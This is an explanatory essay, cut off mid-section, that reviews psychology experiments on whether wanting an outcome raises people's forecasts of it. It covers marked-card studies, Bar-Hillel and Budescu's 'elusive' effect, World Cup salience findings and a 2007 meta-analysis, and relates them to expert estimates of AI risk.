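# Do People Judge What They Want to Be More Likely? The Experiments on Desirability Bias and What They Imply for Expert Estimates of AI Risk

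## What desirability bias is and what counts as evidence for it

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is the tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one doesn't want it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1930s, mostly by asking people about elections, card draws and sports, to find out whether gaining from an outcome is enough on its own to raise the probability a person gives it. For example, an investor might own shares in a drug company and think regulators are 80 percent likely to approve its new drug. She may be right, she may be badly informed, or she may have bought the shares because she already thought approval likely. She shows desirability bias only if wanting approval raised her estimate.

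*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007), a review of the field, uses this causal definition, which excludes much of what people loosely call wishful thinking. The largest exclusion is overoptimism, or expecting good outcomes more than the facts warrant, because it has many causes that involve no wish. Someone may underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody told them what makes a person vulnerable to it. A roulette player may expect red after a run of black because he wrongly believes that the wheel evens things out. Some people give every event too high a percentage, pleasant or unpleasant, and will look like optimists in a survey that asks only about pleasant events. A person can also have a desirability bias and still be too pessimistic, as when a wish lifts a gloomy person's estimate from 20 to 30 percent but the true chance is 50.

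### Why forecasts are a special case

Desirability bias is a form of motivated reasoning, in which a person's goals affect how they think. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one. She argued that people who favor a conclusion still try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't. They search their memory for supporting beliefs without noticing that the search is one-sided. For example, a student who wants to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than failures, and may develop a theory of why her personality suits academic life.

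Krizan and Windschitl find the general evidence for motivated reasoning compelling, but they do not treat it as evidence about forecasts. Much of it concerns judgments that nobody will ever check, such as whether a test one has just failed was a good test. When people forecast whether a certain card will turn up, they know in advance that the outcome will show whether they were right. Krizan and Windschitl call the resulting restraint a verifiability constraint, meaning that people let their wishes influence a judgment less when they believe that someone can or will check it.

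People may even overcorrect when they restrain wishful thinking. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) lists reasons why wanting an outcome could make people expect it less: they brace for disappointment, some fear that voicing hope will jinx the result, and they tend to think more critically about an outcome as it draws near. By the same reasoning, the restraint should be weaker for events decades away, and weaker still for forecasts that nobody will ever score. Finding the size of the bias, and even its direction, therefore requires studies of forecasts themselves.

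### What the election figures can and cannot show

The oldest such data come from elections. Samuel Hayes reported in 1936 that 93 percent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters had expected him to win the 1932 US presidential election, while 73 percent of Herbert Hoover's supporters had expected Hoover to win. Roosevelt won easily. The pattern was still present in 2024. *America confronts the state of its politics in 2024* (2024), a Bright Line Watch report on a survey of 2,750 Americans that autumn, found that 90 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of Republicans expected their own candidate to win. Psychologists call this correlation between what people want and what they expect the preference–expectation link, a term that does not specify the cause.

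Wishful thinking would produce such figures, but so would other causes. Expectations may instead influence preferences, as in a bandwagon effect, where voters come to like a candidate more because they expect him to win. The same information may also affect both. A voter who hears that a candidate is thoughtful may like him more and also rate his chances higher, without either opinion influencing the other.

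A partisan gap in expectations can also arise among people who reason sensibly from limited information. The economists Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, used American surveys from 1952 to 2008 that asked voters whom they would vote for and who would carry their state. About 71 percent expected their own candidate to carry it, and the correlation between intention and expectation was 0.42. Rothschild and Wolfers then modeled a voter without wishful thinking who forecasts by informally polling eleven people, herself and ten friends. Because she counts her own vote, her candidate leads if at least five of the ten friends agree with her, which happens more than half the time in a tied race. The model predicts that 62.6 percent of voters will expect their own side to win, and that the correlation between intention and expectation will be 0.25.

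A fuller version of the model, which allows for friends who vote alike and for news that everyone hears, yields 57.6 percent and a correlation of 0.15. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that it explains about half of the gap between the parties' supporters. That estimate looks high, since the model gives a gap of some 15 points in a tied race and the gap in the surveys is about 40. Still, nobody can attribute the whole 40 points to wishful thinking. Hayes had already written that his figures might reflect wishes or merely "over-subjection to a strictly limited mass of data."

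Questioning the same people repeatedly helps show whether preferences affect expectations or the reverse. Krizan, Miller and Johar (2010), in *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, followed young, uncommitted voters during the month before the election between Barack Obama and John McCain. Participants rated on seven-point scales which candidate they leaned toward and which one they thought would win, weekly for four weeks, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Does wanting to vote for a candidate affect whether you think they'll win* (2010). Preferences shaped later expectations, but not the reverse. This is evidence against a bandwagon effect, in which people come to favor the candidate they expect to win, at least among these voters. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that shared information influenced both, because someone who watches a candidate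 do well in a debate may like him at once but raise their forecast only after a week of favorable commentary.

Statistical controls rarely close that gap, as Krizan and Windschitl explain in their 2009 paper. A researcher would have to control for what each voter has learned about a candidate, as well as how much, because learning that he is thoughtful and learning that he is impetuous have opposite effects on both how much the voter likes him and how likely the voter thinks he is to win.

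A lasting gap between groups' forecasts also doesn't prove that people twist new evidence. In *Wishful thinking in response to events*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) asked 2,019 Germans before and after the 2021 federal election which parties would form the government. Once the result was known, the forecasts of different parties' supporters moved closer together or shifted in parallel. Supporters still favored their own parties in their forecasts, but their reading of the result had not widened the gap.

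### Assigning the wish by chance

Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning which outcome people want. An experimenter shows everyone the same deck of cards, tells a randomly chosen half that a red card will win them five dollars, and tells the other half that it will cost them five dollars. The groups now differ, on average, only in what they want. If the first group expects red more strongly, the desire caused the difference, because people were not assigned to groups based on their prior knowledge or expectations. Some experimenters instead vary the prize from one draw to the next for the same person, for the same purpose.

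The forecaster must also have no control over the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win a race will train harder, so she is right to rate her chances higher. But wanting to draw a particular card gives a person no reason to think that card more likely.

Experimenters can randomly assign people to want an outcome that pays them five dollars, but they cannot assign a lifelong party loyalty or a career. The wishes in these studies are therefore mostly small and new, and an effect that is weak in the laboratory could be stronger outside it. Election surveys cannot settle whether it is, because they do not isolate the effect of desire on judgment.

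### Two ways to ask, and two ways to measure

Researchers ask for expectations in two main forms. A discrete prediction says which outcome will happen, such as red or black, or win or lose. A likelihood judgment states how likely an outcome is, in words or in numbers, and a numerical one is called a stated probability. Desire can affect someone's prediction without affecting their likelihood judgment. For example, someone who knows that half the cards in a deck are red may predict "red" because they would win money on red, but still put the chance of red at exactly 50 percent.

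For discrete predictions, the usual measure is the odds ratio (OR), which is the odds of predicting an outcome when people want it divided by the odds when they do not. Suppose 60 of 100 people predict red when red wins them money, and 40 of 100 do so when red loses them money. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the first group and 40 to 60, or 0.67, in the second, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A value of 1 would mean no effect. People in the first group are only 1.5 times as likely to predict red, so an odds ratio of 2.25 should not be read as "2.25 times as likely". Hayes's figures give an odds ratio of about 36, assuming everyone picked one of the two main candidates, but attributing any of that to wishful thinking would require further evidence.

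The common measure for likelihood judgments is Hedges's g, the difference between two group means in units of the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If people who want red put its chance at 54 percent on average, people who dread it put it at 50 percent, and the standard deviation within each group is 20 points, then g is about 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and Krizan and Windschitl give the matching odds ratios as roughly 1.4, 2.5 and 4.3. Converting g into percentage points requires knowing the standard deviation. If it were 5 points instead of 20, a g of 0.2 would mean a difference of one point.

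### Paying people to be accurate

A participant who says "red" may be expressing a hope rather than a belief. Experimenters try to prevent this by telling participants to be accurate or paying them for correct forecasts. Kunda's review suggests that these accuracy incentives reduce some errors, but only when people have a better way of reasoning available and recognize it as better.

Experimenters can pay a fixed bonus for a correct discrete prediction. For stated probabilities, the standard choice is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a person who cares only about average earnings does best by reporting exactly what they believe. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) sets out the quadratic version. If q is the reported probability, the rule pays 1 − (1 − q)² when the event happens and 1 − q² when it does not. With payments in dollars, someone who believes the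 chance is 70 percent earns 79 cents on average by reporting 70 percent and 75 cents by reporting 90 percent. Small exaggerations cost very little, since reporting 75 percent lowers average earnings by only a quarter of a cent.

If participants also win a prize when the event happens, cautious ones will report a lower probability than they believe, as a form of insurance. Suppose a participant believes an event has a 50 percent chance, will receive an extra dollar if it happens, and values money by its square root, so that each further dollar matters less to her. Because the prize already makes her better off if the event happens, she gains by shifting some of the scoring payment to the case where it doesn't, and her best report is about 41 percent. Armantier and Treich tested this prediction with rolls of two ten-sided dice, and participants who stood to win money from an event did report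 significantly lower probabilities for it. An experiment that pays for accuracy and also offers a prize may therefore hide some wishful thinking, because hedging lowers the reported probability while wishful thinking raises it.

### A stake in the outcome and a stake in the number

In the dice experiment, the prize depended on how the dice fell, regardless of what the participant had said. This gave participants a stake in the outcome, which is what creates a wish. A forecaster has a stake in the stated number when they gain or lose depending on what they say, or on whether others believe it. A shareholder who privately guesses at a drug's chances has a stake in the outcome. A consultant whose client will rehire him only if he forecasts approval has a stake in the stated number, even if he doesn't care what happens to the drug. He can shade his report without changing his belief, in which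 case he has misreported without any desirability bias. Many people have both stakes, such as a chief executive who owns shares and speaks to investors.

The difference matters for experts who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Almost all of them would be worse off if the catastrophe happened, but their income, funding or standing may depend on how high an estimate they give in public. Experiments that give participants a reason to want an outcome are relevant to the experts' stake in whether the catastrophe happens. A suspicion that experts are biased by what they gain from giving a particular estimate needs separate evidence.

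## Card draws: the experiments that seemed to prove wishful thinking

In 1951 the psychologist R. Marks published what was perhaps the first experiment to create a wish and measure its effect on a forecast. According to Krizan and Windschitl, Marks showed children five pairs of card packs. Both packs in a pair held the same proportion of picture cards, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent depending on the pair. Drawing a picture won the child a point with one pack and lost a point with the other. The children knew the proportions and drew one card from each pack. Before each draw Marks asked whether "you expect to pick a picture—what you really believe will happen".

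At every proportion, considerably more children expected a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one, even though a child who reasoned only from the cards would have given the same answer for both packs in a pair. In the 10 percent packs, almost half expected a picture when it won a point, and none did when it lost a point. The odds ratio for the whole experiment was 15.9.

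Irwin repeated the procedure with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much weaker effect. Averaged over all the packs, 61 percent expected a marked card when it would win points and 48 percent when it would lose points, an odds ratio of 1.7. The difference was significant only in the packs where half the cards were marked. Psychologists have since used this design, now called the marked-card experiment, many times.

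Age may explain part of the gap between Marks's result and Irwin's. Morgan (2016), in *Against The Odds*, gave a similar task to adults and to four- and five-year-olds. Both groups predicted a card more often when it brought a reward than when it brought a loss, and this difference was larger among the children. When a card brought a loss, the adults tended to predict the loss.

In most of these experiments the participants drew the cards themselves, and people can feel that they influence a chance event when they carry it out. For example, they are more optimistic about a coin toss if they toss the coin. A player who mistakenly believes she is good at finding the right card therefore has a reason to expect the card she wants. Budescu and Bruderman (1995), in *The relationship between the illusion of control and the desirability bias*, tested this by letting some participants choose their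 cards while the experimenter chose for others. Who chose made no difference to predictions in their first two experiments, but it did in the third, where the same people experienced both arrangements and could easily notice the contrast. Even so, the tendency to predict desirable cards too often was uncorrelated with control. Price and Marquez, who gave each participant only one of the two arrangements, also found that choosing made no difference.

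### Saying it and believing it

A more damaging criticism came from the psychologist Julian Rotter, who suggested in 1954 that participants might be stating their hopes rather than their beliefs. Marks had asked the children what they really believed, but they lost nothing if they were wrong, so they had no need to distinguish the two.

Detke (1957), in *Expectancy Statements as Influenced by Situational Variables*, describes another early experiment, in which Worell gave schoolboys three tests of motor skill and told them that one was a very important measure of athletic ability and the others less so. The boys' predictions, relative to how they had just performed, were lowest for the test that supposedly mattered most. Detke suggests that predicting success at a skill can sound like bragging, while predicting success in a guessing game does not. The boys could affect their own scores, so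 this was not a test of desirability bias. But if Detke is right, what people say they expect depends partly on how it will sound.

Participants may also have said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. Crozier (1973), in *The Interaction of Value and Subjective Probability in Decision Making Under Risk*, pointed out that experimenters in these studies in effect told people that an event was worth a certain sum and asked how likely it was, then raised the sum and asked again. Participants could easily have guessed what was being studied. In the older experiments, the same person announced the card's value and asked for the prediction, and could have hinted at the answer they expected by their tone of voice.

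Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, removed the second problem, the experimenter's influence. Fifteen students each made predictions about 30 decks of ten cards. A computer screen that the experimenter could not see showed them whether a card would win them a dollar, cost them a dollar or do neither, and the computer recorded their predictions. They also earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. The students still predicted cards more often when they wanted them. The experimenter's manner therefore cannot explain the whole effect, although the students could still have guessed the purpose of the study from the screen.

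Other researchers replied to Rotter by giving participants a reason to be accurate. Crandall, Solomon and Kellaway (1955) stressed accuracy in their instructions and still found the effect, with an odds ratio of 1.6, but it was reliable only in decks where 50 percent of the cards were marked. In Irwin and Metzger's *Effects of probabilistic independent outcomes upon predictions* (1966), participants won 10 cents for a correct prediction and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and the card drawn could separately win or lose them money whatever they had predicted. They predicted the desirable cards significantly more often, with an odds ratio of about 2. Budescu and Bruderman combined accuracy instructions with small payments and obtained odds ratios of 3.6, 2.0 and 1.8 in their three experiments. The effects were also significant in decks with other proportions of marked cards, though smaller than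 in the 50 percent decks.

### Why a 50 percent deck is special

These payments answer Rotter less fully than they seem to, because in a 50 percent deck they give no reason to prefer one prediction to the other. Under Irwin and Metzger's terms, a participant who predicts a marked card from such a deck is equally likely to win or lose 10 cents, and the same is true if she predicts an unmarked card. She has to name one of the two, and the prize is the most obvious difference between them. She can name the card she wants without lowering her expected payment and without thinking that card any likelier, which Windschitl and colleagues call biased guessing.

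With other decks, a wishful prediction costs money. If 30 percent of the cards are marked, predicting a marked card loses 4 cents on average under the same terms, while predicting an unmarked one earns 4 cents. The effects that Budescu and Bruderman found outside the 50 percent decks are therefore harder to explain as harmless tie-breaking. Marks's results with 10 percent packs are even harder to explain this way, because the children who expected a picture did so against odds of nine to one.

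Even these predictions need not reflect a distorted sense of the odds. When people predict a series of chance events, they often name the less likely outcome on some trials, although they would be right more often if they always named the more likely one. Windschitl and colleagues add that participants in the older card studies may have felt uneasy about giving the same answer three or more times in a row. Someone might predict a marked card for a few of her 30 percent decks just for variety. If she picks the decks where a marked card would win her money, she will look biased toward desirable cards even though she judges the chance to be 30 percent every time.

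### Why bets do not settle it

Some experiments asked people to bet instead of just saying what they expected. In 1966 Irwin and Snodgrass had participants bet on draws from decks in which the marked card also carried its own prize or penalty, separate from the bet. According to Krizan and Windschitl, 62 percent of participants placed larger bets on desirable cards than on undesirable ones, and 22.5 percent did the reverse. On average, though, the difference was significant only for decks where half the cards were marked. Morlock and Hertz had found much the same in 1964. Reviewers disagree about a third study, by Irwin and Norris Graae in 1968. Crozier counts it as positive because people bet more often on the more desirable card, while Krizan and Windschitl report that tests at each proportion of marked cards found no significant effect.

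A bet is a poor measure of belief when the bettor already has money riding on the event. Suppose a marked card will cost a participant 50 cents, half the cards are marked, and she has to bet 50 cents at even odds on one kind of card or the other. Her total winnings or losses would be:

| Her bet | A marked card comes up | An unmarked card comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a marked card | 0 | −50 cents | −25 cents |
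| On an unmarked card | −100 cents | +50 cents | −25 cents |

Both bets have the same average result, so her choice depends on how she feels about risk. If she is cautious, she will bet on the marked card as insurance, and an experimenter might take her for a pessimist. If she prefers a chance of coming out ahead, she will bet on the unmarked card, and the experimenter might call that wishful thinking. In both cases she may believe the chance of drawing a marked card is 50 percent.

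Krizan and Windschitl suspect that many people dislike the first bet because it means betting against themselves. It may feel unlucky or dull, and it is harder to work out than a bet on the card they want, because the player wins one thing and loses another instead of winning both. When they wrote, they knew of no research on this reluctance. If it is common, it would make people bet on desirable cards without any change in their beliefs.

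Such bets can still mislead other people. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) reports two experiments with laboratory financial markets in which wishful betting by some traders distorted what others believed. Traders who bet on what they wanted appeared to have more favorable information than they had, and the market made wishful thinking worse instead of correcting it.

### Asking for a probability instead

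The most direct way to test whether a prize changes someone's sense of the odds is to ask them for a probability. Pruitt and Hoge did this in 1965, showing participants a random sequence of light flashes in which one color could win them a prize. Some participants predicted the next flash, some bet on it, and others stated its probability. All three kinds of response shifted toward the prize color. For stated probabilities, the effect size (Hedges's g) was 0.55 when participants were not paid for accuracy. With a cash reward for accuracy, it fell to 0.35 and was no longer statistically significant.

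Krizan and Windschitl write that the effect on stated probabilities was clearly smaller than the effect on predictions, but this seems inconsistent with the effect sizes they list. The odds ratio for predictions was 2.1, which is a g of about 0.4 by their own conversion. This experiment is therefore evidence that desire can affect stated probabilities about as much as predictions, at least when accuracy isn't rewarded.

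The weaker result with payment also has more than one possible explanation. Pruitt and Hoge wondered whether the reward made people form their beliefs more carefully or only made them keep their wishes out of their answers. Crozier objected that participants could not tell what they were supposed to be accurate about. If they thought the experimenter was paying for the true probability of the flash, they had good reason to ignore the prize and report the figure the sequence suggested, whatever they felt about the next flash.

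Payment may even have lowered people's estimates. In a 1966 experiment by Slovic, participants judged the contents of bags of chips and stood to earn money if the bags had certain contents. Some overestimated the probability of the contents they wanted, and others underestimated it. The underestimates were most noticeable when Slovic also paid for accuracy, which is what hedging would produce, as it did in Armantier and Treich's dice experiment.

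Price and Marquez avoided this complication in 2005 by offering no reward for accuracy. They used the marked-card design, with points toward prizes, and varied the form of the question between studies. When participants predicted which card would come up, they favored the desirable one, with an odds ratio of 1.3. When other participants stated probabilities, the effect was close to zero in one study (g = 0.02) and slightly negative in another (g = −0.18). On a five-point confidence scale, the effect was −0.14. None of these last three results was statistically significant. An odds ratio of 1.3 is small, equivalent to a g of about 0.14, so the studies could have missed a shift of the same size in stated probabilities. They are still good evidence against a large shift, because accuracy earned no reward and participants therefore had no financial reason to hide their optimism by hedging.

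In one card experiment, people did become more confident of an outcome they wanted. In 1998 Biner and colleagues made half of their participants hungry, then offered participants a hamburger if they picked the winning card out of ten. The hungry ones wanted the hamburger more and were more confident of picking the right card (g = 0.40). But participants rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and someone can feel surer of winning a meal while still knowing that the chance of picking the right card is 10 percent.

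## Bar-Hillel and Budescu's search for an "elusive" effect

The psychologist David Budescu's 1995 card experiments with Bruderman showed that people tend to predict the cards they want. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, published the same year, Maya Bar-Hillel and Budescu tested whether people also judge a wanted outcome more probable. They designed seven experiments to detect this effect, asking for probabilities rather than predictions, and found slight evidence of it in one.

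The table lists all seven, with the effect sizes that Krizan and Windschitl later calculated where the published statistics allowed. A negative g means people gave an outcome a lower probability when they wanted it than when they did not.

| Experiment | Participants judged the chance of | Source of the wish | Reward for accuracy | Effect of the wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | drawing one color from a two-color grid | money won or lost on the draw | yes | none in the wished-for direction (g = 0.13 in the first, −0.45 in the third) |
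| 4 | drawing one color of bead from a jar | money won or lost on the draw | yes | none in the wished-for direction (g = −0.63) |
| 5 | one side in a story winning a contest | appealing details in the story | no | none |
| 6 | one side in a story winning a contest | a lottery ticket | no | slight (g = 0.15) |
| 7 | a large weekly move in the Dow Jones index | a lottery ticket | yes | none |

### Grids and jars

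In a marked-card experiment, participants are told how many cards are marked, so they can repeat that figure when asked for a probability. Bar-Hillel and Budescu instead showed participants a picture of a grid in two colors, or of a jar of beads in two colors, and asked them to estimate the probability that a random draw would produce a particular color. Participants would sometimes win money if that color was drawn and sometimes lose it. Because they had to judge the proportion by eye, someone who stood to profit from red could in principle have seen slightly more red than there was. The most accurate participant would receive an award.

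The estimates were no higher when the color meant a gain, and in the third and fourth experiments they were lower. Krizan and Windschitl call these reversed effects weak, although by their own convention g values of −0.45 and −0.63 are close to medium size. The differences may still have been small in percentage points, because people who look at the same grid probably give similar answers. If the standard deviation was 5 points, a g of −0.63 would be a difference of about 3 points.

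The samples were small. Krizan and Windschitl count 122 people in the four groups that gave probabilities for games of chance and could earn a reward for accuracy. One of those groups was Pruitt and Hoge's, so the other three, Bar-Hillel and Budescu's first, third and fourth experiments, had fewer than 122 participants in total. Any one of these experiments could easily have missed a small effect.

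### Stories and share prices

In the fifth and sixth experiments, Bar-Hillel and Budescu used short stories about two sides competing for something, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Some participants judged how likely one side was to win, and others judged how desirable that win would be.

In the 1993 discussion-paper version of *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu specify that the details used to make one side more appealing in the fifth experiment had no proper bearing on who would win. Describing one parent as devoted would have broken this rule, since devotion could also sway a judge. Asking some participants to imagine that they owned stock in one of the two firms did not, because owning stock gave them a reason to hope the firm would get the contract but no reason to expect it.

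Details that made a side more desirable did not make people think it was more likely to win. Krizan and Windschitl doubt that this was a strong test, because the participants had nothing to gain from either ending and may not have cared which was true.

In the sixth experiment, participants did have something to gain, because Bar-Hillel and Budescu promised them a ticket for a $75 lottery if one side, picked at random, won. Participants gave that side a higher probability than they did when the ticket depended on its rival. The effect was statistically significant but very small (g = 0.15). With a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be a difference of 3 points. Bar-Hillel and Budescu call the result only "some slight evidence". The effect is also almost the same size as the 0.13 in their first experiment, which is classed as a failure because it was not significant, so the contrast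 between the two results should not count for much.

The seventh experiment used a real event. Participants estimated the probability that the Dow Jones index, a measure of US share prices, would change by 20 points or more in a given week. Some would receive a lottery ticket if it did, and others if it did not. Those who wanted a large change did not judge it more likely than the others did.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu had also promised $20 to the participant whose judgments came closest to an expert's. They recognized from participants' comments that this prize might have suppressed a bias. Anyone aiming for the $20 had to predict an expert's judgment rather than give her own. Hedging is not a plausible explanation here, because the $20 did not depend on how the index moved.

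### What Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded

Bar-Hillel and Budescu did not rule out wishful thinking, and seven experiments with small prizes could not have done so. They proposed that desire, where it has an effect, changes which evidence comes to mind, and that people then judge this evidence without bias. An investor who wants regulators to approve a drug may remember an encouraging trial, forget a discouraging one, and so overestimate the chance of approval. If someone hands her the reports of both trials, her wish should make no difference. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning includes the same one-sided search of memory.

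The experiments with grids and jars support only the claim about how people judge evidence they are given, because participants had everything relevant in front of them. The claim about memory is closer to a conjecture. Of the seven experiments, the one on the Dow Jones index probably depended most on what people could recall, and what they wanted had no effect on their judgments there either.

An experiment that W. P. Klein published in 1999 counts against the idea that people are unbiased in judging the evidence they are given. As Krizan and Windschitl describe it, participants would win $15 if a particular one of two competitors won a ten-round contest at estimating numbers of dots. Half of the participants first learned that the competitor they were about to judge had won the opening round. Wanting that competitor to win raised the stated likelihood of a win only in this half. Everyone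 in the informed half had the same news, so it seems that people made more of it when it was welcome.

### The World Cup and the team "of special interest"

Bar-Hillel and Budescu studied football because wishful thinking is notorious there and matches are real events with no visible proportion for participants to copy. In *Predicting World Cup results* (2007), they and Amar asked participants to estimate the probabilities that various teams in the 2002 and 2006 tournaments would win their next games. They promised each participant money if one randomly chosen team won. Participants gave their team a higher probability of winning than did those who would earn money if its opponent won.

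This looks like the effect that had been missing in 1995, but Bar-Hillel and colleagues then found a difference of very similar size without the money. In this follow-up study, they told participants only that one team was "of special interest". People again gave the named team a higher probability than did those who had heard the same about its opponent.

Promising a person money if Brazil beats Germany makes her want Brazil to win, but it also makes Brazil the team she thinks about first. She may then ask herself how Brazil could win, which brings its strengths to mind more than Germany's and raises her estimate of its chances. A participant promised money if Germany wins may do the same for Germany. The two groups would then disagree just as wishful thinkers would, even if desire had no effect on their estimates. Choosing the team at random does not solve this, because it only makes the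 groups alike before the promise and cannot separate the promise's two effects.

For example, suppose that people who profit if Brazil wins give Brazil a 60 percent chance, and people who profit if Germany wins give Brazil 52 percent. Desire, attention or both could have produced the 8-point gap. Now suppose that calling one team or the other "of special interest", with no money involved, produces a 7-point gap. Attention could then explain nearly all of the original gap, leaving little for desire to explain.

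Bar-Hillel and colleagues prefer this explanation because it accounts for both results with a single cause. They say only that the apparent desirability bias "may just be a salience/marking effect", and they are right to be cautious. Hearing that a team is special could lead people to root for it a little, so participants in the follow-up may still have wanted that team to win. Two different causes could also produce effects of the same size by coincidence. A cleaner test would draw everyone's attention to the same team and have some participants gain money, and others lose it, if that team won.

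The marked-card experiments already had this feature. The experimenter singles out the marked card whether it wins or loses money, so attention to it poorly explains why people predict it more often when it wins. The grids and jars also compared a gain with a loss, and people's estimates did not follow their wishes. The lottery-ticket stories, however, had the same weakness as the first World Cup study, because one group's prize depended on one side and the other group's prize depended on its rival. The only positive result from 1995 may therefore also be an effect of attention. The Dow Jones experiment shared this weakness and still produced no effect, so singling out an outcome does not always make people think it more likely.

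Excitement is another possible cause. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argues that having a stake in an outcome arouses people, which they mistake for a sense that the outcome is likely. He found this effect for both desirable and undesirable events. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, cite a later attempt that failed to replicate his result for positive outcomes.

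Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar also wrote a chapter on the football studies, *Wishful thinking in predicting world cup results: Still elusive* (2008). Windschitl and colleagues suggest that the titles may reflect how mixed the published evidence on likelihood judgments is.

### Did the experiments give a wish enough room?

A grid may have been so easy to read that people's wishes had little effect on their estimates. Seybert and Robert Bloomfield ran a card game with known proportions, in which people bet wishfully but stated accurate probabilities.

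An experiment with less obvious answers also supports this objection. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed people charts of an asset's past prices and paid them a bonus for predicting a later price accurately. Some participants also received an award that rose with the price, while others received one that fell with it. Those who gained from high prices predicted significantly higher prices than those who gained from low ones, even though hedging would have pushed their predictions the other way. The bias was smaller for charts that left people less uncertain.

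But Harris and colleagues point out that a bias can have an effect as long as people still have to form an estimate, as they do with grids. In earlier experiments with similar displays, Harris had found that people gave the same display a higher probability when it stood for a bad outcome than when it stood for a neutral one. So what an outcome means to people can change how they read a grid, though in that case it made them more pessimistic. A similar tendency might explain why Bar-Hillel and Budescu's participants sometimes gave higher probabilities to draws that would cost them money. The World Cup studies avoid the objection, since nobody can read a team's chances off a picture, but the attention problem makes their positive result hard to interpret.

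The accuracy payments are harder to rule out as an explanation. Six of the seven experiments from 1995 offered participants a real prize. Five of these also rewarded accuracy, and in those five, wanting an outcome did not raise participants' estimates of its likelihood. It did raise them in the lottery-ticket stories, where accuracy earned nothing. The payments may have suppressed the bias, or a story may leave more room for interpretation than a grid, and the experiments cannot separate these two explanations.

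The earlier experiments do not settle whether payment reduces the bias. Payment shrank the effect in Pruitt and Hoge's experiment, but Price and Marquez found no effect even without payment. In Mayraz's experiment, the size of the accuracy bonus made no difference to the bias, though there could still be a difference between a small bonus and none. Even if payment does reduce the bias, Rotter's criticism suggests that the paid answers may be the better measure of belief.

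The remaining objection is that the prizes were too small for anyone to care about. A ticket for a $75 lottery is worth $1.50 on average if there are fifty tickets. An experiment by Windschitl and colleagues partially answers this objection. When half the cards in a deck had a certain mark, participants predicted that mark 77 percent of the time if it would win them a dollar and 36 percent of the time if it would lose them one. Participants who gave probabilities instead put the chance at 51 percent and 47 percent on average. A dollar was evidently enough to make participants care about the outcome, but it barely changed their probability estimates.

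The answer is only partial because a very weak wish can settle a choice between two equally likely cards, but changing a person's estimate of the odds may take a stronger one. The World Cup experiment did not provide a stronger wish, since participants still wanted a team to win because of money attached to it at random, not because they had supported it for years.

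## The 2007 meta-analysis of the experiments

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a weak effect. A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the larger ones, so it can find an effect that each experiment missed. Krizan and Windschitl included one in their 2007 review, which they believed to be the first broad review of research on desirability bias.

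The 2007 meta-analysis included an experiment only if the experimenter varied how much people wanted an outcome, people had no real control over that outcome, and they forecast it by making a prediction, judging its likelihood or placing a bet. This excluded surveys of voters and sports fans, as well as the many studies in which people think they are less likely than others to fall ill.

Krizan and Windschitl searched databases of psychology papers and dissertations and asked the members of two professional societies for unpublished data. They found only 17 reports, two of them unpublished. They later counted 30 studies in this literature. Fourteen asked for predictions in games of chance, nine for likelihood judgments in games of chance, and seven for likelihood judgments about more realistic events, such as contests between people.

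### The three averages

| What people forecast | Form of the answer | Average effect of desire | 95% interval | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | prediction | OR = 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 | 12 | 841 |
| Games of chance | likelihood judgment | g = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 9 | 286 |
| More realistic events | likelihood judgment | g = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 | 5 | 409 |

The 95 percent interval is the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well, assuming that every experiment measured the same underlying effect.

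The average odds ratio of 2.26 is close to a medium effect. It is equivalent to 60 in 100 people predicting a card when they want it and 40 in 100 predicting it when they don't. The average excludes Marks's experiment with children, whose odds ratio was far higher than the rest, and a 1964 study by Scheibe, who found no significant effect but did not report the percentages needed to calculate its size. The other odds ratios ranged from 1.3 to 3.7, and the highest came from a blackjack game that Lench and Ditto had not yet published. Unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the average, because it would take about 169 undiscovered experiments with no effect to make it statistically insignificant.

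When people judged likelihoods in games of chance, the average effect was almost exactly zero. If the standard deviation of their answers was 20 percentage points, a g of 0.01 is a fifth of a point, and the interval runs from 2 points too pessimistic to about 2 points too optimistic. Krizan and Windschitl also converted both averages for games of chance to odds ratios, which were 2.26 for predictions and 1.01 for likelihood judgments. The difference was highly statistically significant. The figure of 286 people is doubtful because elsewhere in the review the same nine samples appear as groups of 122 and 236, which add up to 358.

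For more realistic events, desire raised likelihood judgments slightly (g = 0.20, or 4 points with the same standard deviation). This result is less secure than the one for predictions, since 19 undiscovered studies that found no effect would be enough to overturn it. The average covers only five of the seven experiments. Bar-Hillel and Budescu found no significant effect in the other two but did not publish enough detail to calculate its size. Including them would probably have lowered the average.

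### Darts, dots and trivia

One of the five was Bar-Hillel and Budescu's experiment with lottery tickets, which found only a slight effect. The other four were contests between people, and their results differed widely.

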